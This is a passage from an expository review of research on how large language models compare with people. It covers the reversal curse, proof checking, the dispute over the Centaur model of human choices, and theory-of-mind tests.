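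### Facts learned in one direction

The same approach works for single facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented famous people, so that no model could have read about them, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about them. For example, they trained it on the statement that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". They then asked the model who Daphne Barrington is, and who directed "A Journey Through Time". For other people, the training sentences gave the description first. There were 30 facts of each type, each in 30 wordings.

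| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse | Asked in reverse with the fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

The last column shows the control, in which the sentence appeared in the prompt after three solved examples. GPT-3 reversed it every time, so it could evidently handle the logic. It failed only when it had to retrieve the fact from its weights.

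Like Hu and Frank, Berglund and colleagues checked the probabilities the model assigned. For people whose names came first in the training sentences, the right name was no more probable than a random one. Larger models, more data and different training settings didn't help.

They also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It identified a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it named the child in at least one of ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

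The cause seems to be that these LLMs are trained to predict text from left to right. Training on "A is B" teaches such a model to predict B after A but doesn't directly reinforce predicting A after B, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which is trained to fill in gaps instead, scored about 80% on reversed facts, while Llama scored 0%.

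In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both directions while keeping names intact, which greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions. They argue that adding more text isn't enough, since most facts are rare even on the whole internet. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a change to the training data called an identity bridge to raise a small model's success rate on reversal tasks from nearly zero to 50%.

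A model that gets better at answering reversed questions may not have stored a single fact that it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared several training methods and found that reversal worked only if training explicitly made the model predict the item that would otherwise have been only its starting point. Inside the models, the two directions appeared to be stored as separate entries. A reversed question is therefore a weak test of transfer for a model trained this way, because its training already covered that direction.

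### Writing proofs and checking them

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on 15 tasks in abstract logic. Models had to write proofs, check them, or work on proofs with parts masked or steps missing. The statements consist of letters such as A and B, so there are no facts about the world to recall. A program checks every step of the proofs that models write.

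Most of the tasks need the same rules of inference, such as that "A and B" implies A. But writing a proof also requires a plan and accurate notation. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a correct strategy in English, but its formal proof failed early because it parsed "p and q and r" as "(p and q) and r", when the notation in the prompt grouped it as "p and (q and r)".

A second checker allows for slips like this by repairing minor errors and stopping only at serious ones. On the 400 easiest problems, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 60% to 94%, GPT-5.2's from 84% to 98%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 93% to 99%. GPT-4o's score rose only from 10% to 15%, presumably because the model seldom had a sound plan. The second checker may be slightly too lenient, since it accepts a step that takes the left half of an "and" statement when the proof needed the right half.

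These problems typically involve only three letters, so there are eight combinations of true and false. The best models did much worse on some of the harder tasks, and none solved the hardest, though newer models might.

Comparing how well a model writes and checks whole proofs can't isolate its knowledge of the rules, because a model might know every rule and still plan badly. Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore also tested models on the same inference in two settings. Models often wrote a proof with a step that doesn't follow, then correctly rejected that step when they saw it on its own. Even the strongest models did this. Not knowing the rule can't explain the mistake, because the model applied the rule correctly when it checked the step.

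The opposite can also happen. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 grading a student's solution whose steps were in scrambled order. The model calculated every value itself, confirmed that the numbers matched, and found no real flaw in the student's reasoning.

### Missing knowledge or a missing link

People can also define concepts they can't apply. A student can memorize the definition of a Nash equilibrium but be unable to find one in a new game. People also find it harder to recall a list backwards than forwards, though Berglund and colleagues know of no human failure as complete as GPT-3's.

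This is a serious problem for the potemkin results, because Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their tasks to people. They only point to some errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, so they are assuming that a definition is a keystone for people. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) argues that a different comparison between people and language models overestimated human performance. A simple remedy is to give people the same tasks and count only those who first define the concept correctly. If these people also got 40% of the edits wrong, the models' failures would not be unique to models.

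Even a gap that people don't share may only show that a model failed to connect two pieces of knowledge. GPT-4o could define the ABAB rhyme scheme and could tell that "soft" doesn't rhyme with "out", but it didn't apply the two together when completing the poem.

To find out whether a model lacks knowledge or just fails to apply it, a tester can offer help that contains no information about the concept, such as more time or an instruction to recall the definition and check the answer against it. If GPT-4o then replaced "soft" with "about", it already had the knowledge it needed. If it kept suggesting words that don't rhyme, and did well only after seeing many solved examples, it probably lacked some of that knowledge. The tester should also give the same help with concepts the model can't define. If the model improved on those too, that would suggest the help works in some more general way.

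*Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) comes close to this. Models judged drafts that involved an ambiguous reference, where the tempting but wrong reading matched the label of a field. GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 with no reasoning and 0.942 at its highest reasoning setting. Guessing would give 0.5, so without reasoning the model was consistently following the wrong reading. Extra reasoning added nothing to its training, so it must already have had most of what it needed. In the main experiment, the models judged correct drafts to be wrong 1,310 times. In 33% of these cases they stated the right reading but followed the label anyway, and in 66% they never mentioned the right reading.

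More reasoning doesn't always improve a model's answers, so a model that fails to improve may still have the knowledge. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models would reject definitions that researchers had falsified, for example by leaving something out. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one ordinary model rejected. Sometimes they filled in the missing part themselves, and in other cases they noticed the problem but accepted the definition anyway. A tester who suspects this can ask the model directly about the missing part.

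The same method would work for the reversal curse. A model that can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could list famous actors and recall each one's mother. If it found Tom Cruise that way, the fact was in its weights, but it couldn't recall the son directly from the mother's name. If it couldn't name Cruise's mother either, it lacked the fact.

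## The dispute over Centaur, a model of human choices

A language model can also learn to predict what people will do in psychology experiments. If it predicts well, it may have learned how people respond to each task, or it may have learned habits that people show in almost any task, such as pressing the same key again. The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, July 2025). Other researchers have since disagreed about why it predicts so well.

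### How Centaur learned to predict choices

Centaur is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available LLM from Meta with 70 billion weights. For the training data, Binz and colleagues wrote out 160 psychology experiments in ordinary English. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each text starts with the instructions and then follows one participant through a whole session. In one experiment, participants learn which trees grow well in two gardens. The text describes how leafy and branchy each tree is, then gives the key the participant pressed and the points that followed.

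The researchers trained Centaur to predict only the participants' choices, not the rest of the text. They left Llama's original weights unchanged and trained extra ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

They measured the predictions by negative log-likelihood:

negative log-likelihood = −ln(probability the model gave to the choice the person made).

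A model that gave the actual choice a probability of 0.8 scores 0.22, and lower scores are better. A probability of 0.5 scores 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 scores 4.61, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. The researchers averaged the scores over all the choices in a test.

### The tests in the original paper

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with Llama before fine-tuning and with 14 cognitive and statistical models, most of them formulas that psychologists use for particular kinds of experiment. A typical formula keeps a running estimate of what each option pays and assigns a higher probability to choosing the options that pay more. Centaur beat these models in all but one experiment.

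They then tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table shows average negative log-likelihoods.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The test with a new cover story used the two-step task. In the version that Centaur had trained on, participants choose one of two spaceships, which usually flies to one planet but sometimes to another, and then choose an alien who may have treasure. The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. The test with a new structure used a game with three options. Centaur had trained on similar games with two options, and Psych-101 also had games with more than three. Centaur also predicted people's choices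 well in six other experiments, including ones on moral decisions and economic games.

On this basis, Binz and colleagues wrote that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". They called it a foundation model of human cognition, but they didn't claim to have a theory of the mind. They described turning the model into a unified theory as the next step.

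In a study of economic games, Centaur predicted people's responses with 64% accuracy and an artificial player's with 35%. Binz and colleagues included the study to show that Centaur predicts non-human behaviour poorly. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* said the researchers had concluded that Centaur could predict behaviour with up to 64% accuracy across a series of experiments, but that figure comes from this study alone.

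### Taking away the instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was relying on statistical cues and ignoring the tasks. They picked the four tasks on which it had done best, including the one with the trees, and changed the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial.
- They removed everything except the participant's choices, leaving a bare list of keys.
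- They replaced the instructions with a misleading rule, which said always to "output the character J" after the bracket that precedes each choice, whatever else the text said.

They argued that a model that understood the tasks should do about as well as guessing in the first two conditions, and worse than the cognitive models. With the misleading rule, it should predict J every time, so its predictions would differ from people's choices.

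None of this happened consistently. Given only the choices, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks. Without instructions, and with the misleading rule, it beat them on all four, and it beat Llama on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial cues. They added that their results don't show that the general approach is invalid.

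Live Science gives the misleading instruction as "Please choose option A" and reports that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers. The paper contains neither that instruction nor a count of correct answers. It measures only how well Centaur predicted participants' choices, whether or not those choices were good.

This difference affects what the misleading rule can show. Binz and colleagues had trained Centaur to predict participants' choices, not to obey instructions. The participants in these experiments had never received the rule about J, and the text showed them pressing other keys. A person who understood the rule perfectly but had to predict the next key would soon conclude that the participant was ignoring it. The first choice in each session would be a better test, because nothing in the text contradicts the rule yet. Liu and Ding don't report first choices separately.

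### What past choices can explain

People's choices can often be predicted from their earlier ones. Suppose someone repeats their previous choice 80% of the time, and a program always assigns a probability of 0.8 to a repeat. The program scores 0.22 on four out of five choices and 1.61 on the other, for an average of 0.50. That is much better than the 0.69 it would get by assigning even odds (lower is better), and it needs no information about the instructions, the options or the rewards.

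In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They found that Centaur could beat cognitive models without any description of the task, but did worse than those models on other tasks when the past choices were removed.

Some of the cognitive models were easy to beat in this way because they don't use past choices. In an earlier version of the Nature paper, *Centaur* (2024), the formula for several tasks, including a test of memory for digits, depends only on which answer was best, and the formula for grammar judgements depends only on the question's position in the test.

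Other cognitive models, such as the one for the spaceship task, do include a tendency to repeat earlier choices, as *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) describes. But Binz and colleagues gave each cognitive model a single set of parameters for all participants. Centaur's input included each participant's earlier choices, so it could adjust to the individual.

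In an invented example, half the participants repeat 95% of their choices and the other half repeat 65%, so the average is still 80%. A model that uses a probability of 0.8 for everyone scores 0.50, while one that estimates each person's own rate scores 0.42. The second score is 0.08 better without the model learning anything about the task. By comparison, Centaur's average lead over the cognitive models was about 0.13.

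This explanation fits the condition in which Liu and Ding gave Centaur only the choices. But Centaur's success in that condition doesn't show that it ignores the rest of the text when that text is included.

The condition without instructions is harder to interpret because the text still described every tree, choice and reward, and a reader could probably infer the participant's goal from these. Centaur may have predicted the choices from past choices, from the trees and rewards, or from both.

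On all four tasks, Centaur did significantly better with the original text than in any of the three conditions. Past choices cannot explain the difference, because they were the same every time. The original text may have supplied useful information, or, as Liu and Ding suggest, it may just have looked more like the training data.

Liu and Ding describe the problem as overfitting, which usually means that a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. But Centaur did well on new participants. If it relies on people's tendency to repeat themselves, "shortcut" is a better word, because that tendency also holds for people and cover stories that were not in its training data.

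For the same reason, the tests with magic carpets and a third option don't rule out the shortcut. The logic questions are more useful, since knowing someone's answer to one question should help little in predicting the next. Fine-tuning improved the predictions on these questions from 1.92 to 1.65. But the questions were based on the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers, and giving five answers equal probabilities would score slightly better, at 1.61. Binz and colleagues don't report a chance level, and their average may include other kinds of response, so it is hard to tell how much Centaur had learned about how people reason.

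Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that Liu and Ding had not refuted the broader programme, because they tested only four tasks and Centaur still did best with the full text. But he thought they had done enough to shift the burden of proof. Live Science asked the Centaur team about the findings but had received no response by publication.

### Blanking out the details

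Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the shortcut explanation on many more experiments. They fine-tuned 14 models smaller than Centaur, with 135 million to 14 billion weights, on Psych-101 and tested these instead of Centaur itself. Several predicted new participants' choices about as well as Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur did, so the results are probably relevant to Centaur.

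They then tested eight of the models on 27 experiments, removing information from the text in steps. In the most informative condition, they kept the layout of each trial but replaced the details with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points". A model that relied only on past choices, or on the layout, should have done about as well as before.

To compare experiments with different numbers of options, they calculated how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

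retention = (ln k − score with the changed text) ÷ (ln k − score with the original text),

where k is the number of options and ln k is the score for guessing. With two options, for example, a model that scored 0.49 on the original text and 0.59 on the changed text would have a retention of about 0.5.

| Text the model received | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Original text | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
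| Details replaced with vague phrases, minimal instructions | −0.12 |
| Past choices only, minimal instructions | −0.26 |

Replacing the details did far more harm than removing the instructions, which did little, consistent with Liu and Ding. Oh and Gobet attribute 75.7% of the total loss to the content of the trials and 12.5% to the instructions. They confirm that past choices were enough on the two tasks of this type that Xie and Zhu examined, but find that they were not enough on average.

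A model with no useful information could get a retention of zero by giving every option the same probability. These models scored below zero, so they must have made confident mistakes. Some of the loss may come from the strangeness of the text, since the models had never trained on texts full of vague phrases. The experiment is good evidence that the models normally use the details of the trials, but it doesn't show how much someone could predict from past choices alone. To measure that, researchers could train a separate model on only past choices and compare its score with Centaur's.

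In another test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects. Each trial was independent, and shuffling barely changed the models' predictions. In a second experiment, people chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and each offer depended on their previous answer. Here, shuffling did change the predictions, as it should. A model that predicted choices in every experiment mainly from the last few keys pressed would have been sensitive to order in both.

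Oh and Gobet's results are less favourable to the claim that models like Centaur can predict behaviour in any experiment. All 14 of their fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning on the experiments in Psych-101, but only three did on 18 other experiments. Larger models did better on these 18, so Centaur, with 70 billion weights, may do better still. But Oh and Gobet would trust their own models' predictions only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

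### Leaving Centaur to make its own choices

All these scores measure how well a model predicts the next choice when it is given the real earlier choices. A model can do this well but still fail to produce a realistic series of choices. Suppose someone plays one slot machine 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and switches to another for 45 plays. A program that always predicts a repeat is wrong once in 99 predictions. If the program played by itself, it would never switch machines.

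Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let Centaur play by itself, adding each choice and its reward to the text before asking for the next choice. In their first task, one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the machines swapped after 50 trials. Centaur's preference changed only weakly after the swap, with large differences between runs. In some runs, it played the same machine to the end. Llama predicted choices in this task less accurately than Centaur but adapted more clearly when it played by itself.

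That comparison has some limitations. The models had to predict choices generated by a simple learning formula, not by people. The researchers used a version of Llama that had been trained to follow instructions, which may have helped it. Small errors can also build up when a model continues from its own output, as they did for the models that predicted orbits.

The evidence on a second task is mixed. In the horizon task, people choose between two machines either once or six times. They are more willing to try the less promising machine with six choices, because they can use what they learn. Binz and colleagues had run Centaur on this task by itself and reported that it earned about as much as people did (an average of 54.12 points, compared with 52.78 for people) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of remaining choices did not affect Centaur's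 behaviour as it does people's. The two groups summarised the choices differently, so it isn't clear how far their findings conflict.

Centaur did worst on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. The player sorts cards by colour, shape or number and has to work out the right rule from feedback, but the rule occasionally changes without warning. A formula made for this test predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur played by itself, it made many more mistakes than people, both by sticking to a rule that no longer worked and by abandoning one that still worked.

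This test comes closer to a transfer task than the magic carpets do, because the habit of repeating doesn't help when the rule changes. But the player must also match cards from written descriptions, and Namazova and colleagues don't report whether Centaur could do that when the rule was obvious. Some of its mistakes may have been matching errors.

### Prediction without a theory

Other critics think Centaur would be a poor model of cognition even if all its predictions were right. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that the model was never severely tested and that it behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions. They also argue that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it, and that explanation is the main goal of cognitive science.

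*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that a theory of cognition explains behaviour by proposing mechanisms, which rule some behaviour out. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes. Orr and colleagues think that Centaur could learn to predict data showing this pattern as readily as real data. If so, its success with real data is little evidence of how human memory works. They didn't test this, but it would be fairly simple to reverse the pattern of forgetting in some memory data, fine-tune Llama on the result and see how well it predicts the reversed data.

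They also ask what anyone would learn if Centaur predicted badly. The fault could be in the training data, the fine-tuning method, the design of the network or any of its 70 billion weights, and none of these corresponds to a claim about the mind. When a formula with a learning rate and a tendency to repeat choices predicts badly, researchers know which assumptions to doubt.

They also object that people and Centaur did not do the same tasks. In one experiment, people had to press a button quickly when they saw one colour on a screen and do nothing when they saw another. Centaur's input was a written record with phrases such as "You see colour1". Nobody has tested whether people respond the same way to the written versions.

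Binz and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the charge that prediction contributes nothing to theory, because they used Centaur to improve a theory. In the experiment they chose, people picked between two products after seeing which of four experts had rated each product positively. Some experts were more reliable than others. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to generate the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the best expert if there is a tie. They turned this into a formula and compared it with Centaur using AIC, a measure of fit that includes a penalty for extra parameters. Lower scores are better. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

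They then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted much better than the formula. In all of them, people had preferred a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies. The new formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and it describes how people choose in a form anyone can understand.

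The improved formula also bears on the shortcut, because it uses only the experts' ratings, not past choices. If Centaur's lead had come mainly from people's tendency to repeat their choices, comparing Centaur with the first formula would not have led the researchers to a better use of the ratings. The formula did have an advantage, because the researchers fitted it separately to each participant.

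Oh and Gobet recommend using such models to estimate a noise ceiling, the best score that any model could achieve given that people are partly unpredictable. They treat their own models as estimates of this kind rather than as theories. Even for this purpose, it matters what information the model uses. A psychologist whose theory scores 0.60 on an experiment where the ceiling is 0.45 (lower is better) knows that the theory is missing something. But if the lower score comes from people's tendency to repeat their choices, the psychologist may look for a flaw in the theory's account of learning when the theory only lacks a term for habit.

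### The LAPITHS comparisons

If a general-purpose chatbot could predict choices as well as Centaur, good predictions would be weaker evidence of human-like processes. Da Pelo and colleagues tested this in 2026 as part of their LAPITHS framework. They let five LLMs look up a document about the rewards in the spaceship task, but did not fine-tune them. On 300 decisions, the models scored between 0.54 (Llama 4 Maverick) and 0.58 (DeepSeek-R1). In the test with magic carpets, Centaur had scored 0.51 and the cognitive model 0.61.

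Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers aren't strictly comparable. They could not consistently obtain probabilities from the LLMs, so they asked for each decision 150 times and counted the answers. The counts don't reliably show the probabilities, because the LLMs ran at a setting that makes a model give its most probable answer nearly every time. A model that gives one key a probability of 0.6 might choose it in almost all 150 attempts.

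A bigger problem is that the document may have revealed each trial's reward in advance, giving the LLMs help that neither people nor Centaur had. Participants had to choose before they knew the reward. When the researchers removed information about the current trial's rewards from the document in a control experiment, Llama 4 Maverick's score rose to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, close to the 0.693 for guessing. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that ordinary LLMs can match Centaur.

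Da Pelo and colleagues also rated Centaur's plausibility as a model of human cognition on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.96 for matching human behaviour on the spaceship task, 0.37 for the range of abilities it covers and 0.17 for having the mechanisms that theories of human learning propose. The overall score was 0.42, with mechanisms given half the weight. Other weightings gave overall scores between 0.32 and 0.51.

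Centaur's low score for mechanisms is based mostly on its design. The researchers gave it no credit for learning during the task, because its weights don't change, and none for planning, because it has no explicit record of where each spaceship tends to go. But a language model can respond to feedback in its input without changing its weights. A network can also represent things that nobody built into it. The one trained on taxi routes, for example, represented the current intersection. Researchers would have to examine Centaur's internal activity to find out whether it keeps track of where the spaceships tend to go.

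Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity could predict people's brain scans during the two-step task better than Llama's could. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that such similarity is easy to produce. They showed LLMs an example of human activity in 14 brain regions, asked them to write out numbers for each decision, and reported high correlations with real scans. An LLM could achieve this largely by copying the example, so a high correlation with brain data can arise without the LLM resembling a brain.

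### A task that could decide the dispute

Nai Ding told Live Science that researchers should always test whether a model trained on one task can also solve tasks that need the same kind of knowledge but were not part of its training. Without such tests, he said, people might conclude too early that a single model captures human cognition and overlook the problems that remain.

In a suitable task, the instructions and the past choices would lead to opposite predictions. For example, participants could play two slot machines for 30 trials and try to win as many points as possible. Most would settle on the machine that gives more points. The experimenter would then tell them to win as few points as possible. Nearly everyone who understood the new instruction should switch to the other machine at once, although both their habits and their past rewards favour the first one.

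The important choice is the first one after the new instruction, because a model could copy the switch after that. Suppose 90% of people switch. A model that gives switching a probability of 0.9 would score 0.33 on that choice. A model that gives repeating the previous choice a probability of 0.8 would score 1.47, far worse than the 0.69 for guessing. The difference between the two models' scores is much larger than any gap between Centaur and the cognitive models in the tests with two options.

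Unlike in Liu and Ding's test, the participants would read the same instruction as the model. The researchers would need to collect new data for this. They could also search the public Psych-101 dataset for experiments that already contain such a change.

Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. Another group of participants should get an instruction that gives them no reason to switch, such as a notice that the machines have been renamed. This would reveal whether a model predicts a switch after any interruption. The researchers should also ask each model which machine has paid more, to check that it can follow the record.

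They should run the test on Llama as well. If Llama predicts the switch and Centaur doesn't, fine-tuning on Psych-101 probably made Centaur give too much weight to past choices. If both fail despite passing the check, Llama may never have been able to apply such an instruction, in which case the fine-tuning did not cause Centaur's failure.

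## Giving machines tests made for people

The dispute over Centaur was about predicting people's choices, but researchers more often compare models with people by giving both the same psychological test. Like exams, these tests may work only because there are things people can't do. For instance, a vocabulary quiz is a fair guide to how much someone has read because hardly anyone memorizes a dictionary. The same quiz wouldn't measure how much a program had read if the program had a dictionary in its memory.

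Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, use the mirror test to illustrate the problem. An experimenter puts a red dot on a child's forehead and shows her a mirror. If she touches her own forehead instead of the reflection, she evidently recognises herself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but that wouldn't show that it recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children.

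### Sam and the bag of popcorn

Researchers have argued most about theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe, want and know. The standard test is a story about somebody with a false belief. In one version, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. What does she believe is in the bag? In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. Where will John look for the cat?

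In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave such stories to several LLMs and reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-old children. He favored the conclusion that the tests are valid and LLMs now have theory of mind. The only alternative, he argued, was that LLMs don't have it and psychologists must rethink the tests they use on children.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, argued that the tests can be valid for children while a machine that passes them remains suspect, because people judge a mind partly by how it is likely to be producing its answers. He then altered Kosinski's stories so that the usual answer became wrong, and GPT-3.5 mostly still gave that answer.

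| Story | Alteration | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the usual, now wrong, answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bag | The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Bag | Sam can't read | 98% |
| Bag | A friend told Sam it holds popcorn, and she believes him or her | 97% |
| Bag | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| Cat | The containers are transparent | 94% |
| Cat | The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% |
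| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

A simple shortcut would explain these errors. In stories of this kind the character usually holds an outdated or mistaken belief, so a model could pass the originals by always choosing that belief. The question about Mark is the best test of this, because a reader only has to remember who moved the cat. (The story does muddy things slightly by adding that neither man knows what happened in the room while they were away.)

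GPT-3.5's answers also depended on how the question ended. With the transparent bag, it gave the correct answer, "popcorn", a probability of 58% when completing a sentence about what Sam loves eating. In an earlier version of Ullman's paper, it got this sentence wrong too, apparently because the prompt contained one extra space. When completing a sentence about where Mark would look for the cat, it gave the basket a probability of 54% and the box 43%.

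Ullman thinks a few such failures should outweigh many successes. If a machine gets a hundred questions like 5 × 5 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, he says, nobody should conclude that it has learned 99% of multiplication. This is a good reason not to average the scores, but failing the harder question doesn't prove that the machine can't multiply, since plenty of people who know how to multiply would also fail on 213 × 261 without paper.

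Some of the altered stories make extra demands of this sort. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) changed the story of the transparent container in small steps to find out where models go wrong. It found that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model that lacks this common sense about containers could fail the story even if it tracked beliefs well, but this gap wouldn't explain the mistake about Mark.

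### Better scores on the standard tests

Kosinski's study, published in 2024, used a stronger test. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks that models could not have memorized. Each task also came with matching stories in which the character's belief was true, so a model could not pass by always choosing the mistaken belief. GPT-4, the best of 11 models, solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. In the same year, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection.

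GPT-4's lead over people was partly confined to the famous tests. In *ToMBench* (2024), which covers many kinds of social reasoning, people scored 86.1% overall and the best version of GPT-4 scored 75.3%, but GPT-4 beat people on the false-belief task. *ToMBench* warns against calling this human-level theory of mind.

Models also have trouble using what they can say about a person's beliefs to predict or judge that person's behaviour. Someone who doesn't know that the milk in a sealed carton has gone off will probably buy it, and we wouldn't call that foolish. A test called SimpleToM asks what a character knows, what the character will do, and whether the behaviour was reasonable. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 scored about 90% on identifying the characters' mental states, 50% on predicting their behaviour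 and 15% on judging it.

More recent studies found similar gaps. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o came close to human judgements on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of what people would do also fitted poorly with its inferences about what they believed and wanted. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini was poor at choosing actions that depended on other people's beliefs, whether the task involved one person's belief or a belief about a belief. Both models date from 2024, so these results don't establish what the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 can do.

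Ullman's stories may no longer be a fair test for those newer models, because developers could have trained the models on them since they were published. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" the failures.

Hu and colleagues also think that many of the two sides' claims are compatible, because "having theory of mind" can mean different things. Suppose a person sees an action A and infers a mental state M by a process f, while a model is given A and infers M′ by a process f′. The weakest claim is that the answers match (M = M′). A stronger claim is that the processes match (f = f′). The strongest adds that this shared process uses a theory of how mental states cause actions to infer mental states from the actions observed. Most of the positive findings support only the weakest claim, while most of the negative ones address the stronger claims.

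### How psychologists test babies and animals

Psychologists have a similar problem with babies, who can't explain why they prefer one puppet to another. In 2007, researchers reported that babies prefer a helpful puppet, but a second group later attributed this preference to the bouncing of the climber. The original researchers had carefully tested whether babies just liked upward motion more than downward motion, and whether they would show the same preference with an inanimate object. The babies showed no clear preference in those control experiments, but none of them controlled for the bounce.

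The second group's test may also have been flawed. According to the 2015 reply, its new scenes hid the climber's goal. If so, the babies lacked the information they needed to tell helping from hindering. SCALPEL raises a similar doubt about the transparent bag.

The large 2024 replication found no preference for the helper, which may count against the bounce explanation as well as the original claim. If the laboratories kept a bounce only in the helping scenes, babies who liked bouncing should still have chosen the helper.

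Mitchell's lecture essay, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, recommends this sort of exchange as a model for AI research, where she thinks it is rare. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the same case from research on animals. In one of their examples, chimpanzees saw a picture and then picked the matching one from several choices, and they were right more than 90% of the time. Further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which picture to pick in which situation, rather than learning to match pictures.

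The number of examples can also change what an animal learns. In another experiment, pigeons trained on 24 pictures memorized the answers, while pigeons trained on up to 768 learned a general rule.

Rane and colleagues then tested GPT-4o on transitive inference, such as concluding that A is bigger than C because A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. Rats and wasps can do something like this. The following details come from the draft of *Position* that went out for review.

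GPT-4o received a list of comparisons between neighbouring items, such as A and B or B and C, and had to compare items further apart. It scored 100% on simple questions with letters, 97% with animals ranked by their real size, and 92% with random strings. Its score fell to 78% when the list ranked small animals as bigger than large ones.

The researchers next removed the words for size. They used a task from animal research. GPT-4o saw two unrelated words at a time, chose one, and was told whether the choice was correct. There were seven words, which we can call A to G. A was correct when paired with B, B was correct when paired with C, and so on. GPT-4o learned each pair within three to five attempts. It then had to choose between words it had never seen together, such as B and F. An animal that has learned the order chooses B. GPT-4o scored 40%, roughly what guessing would produce.

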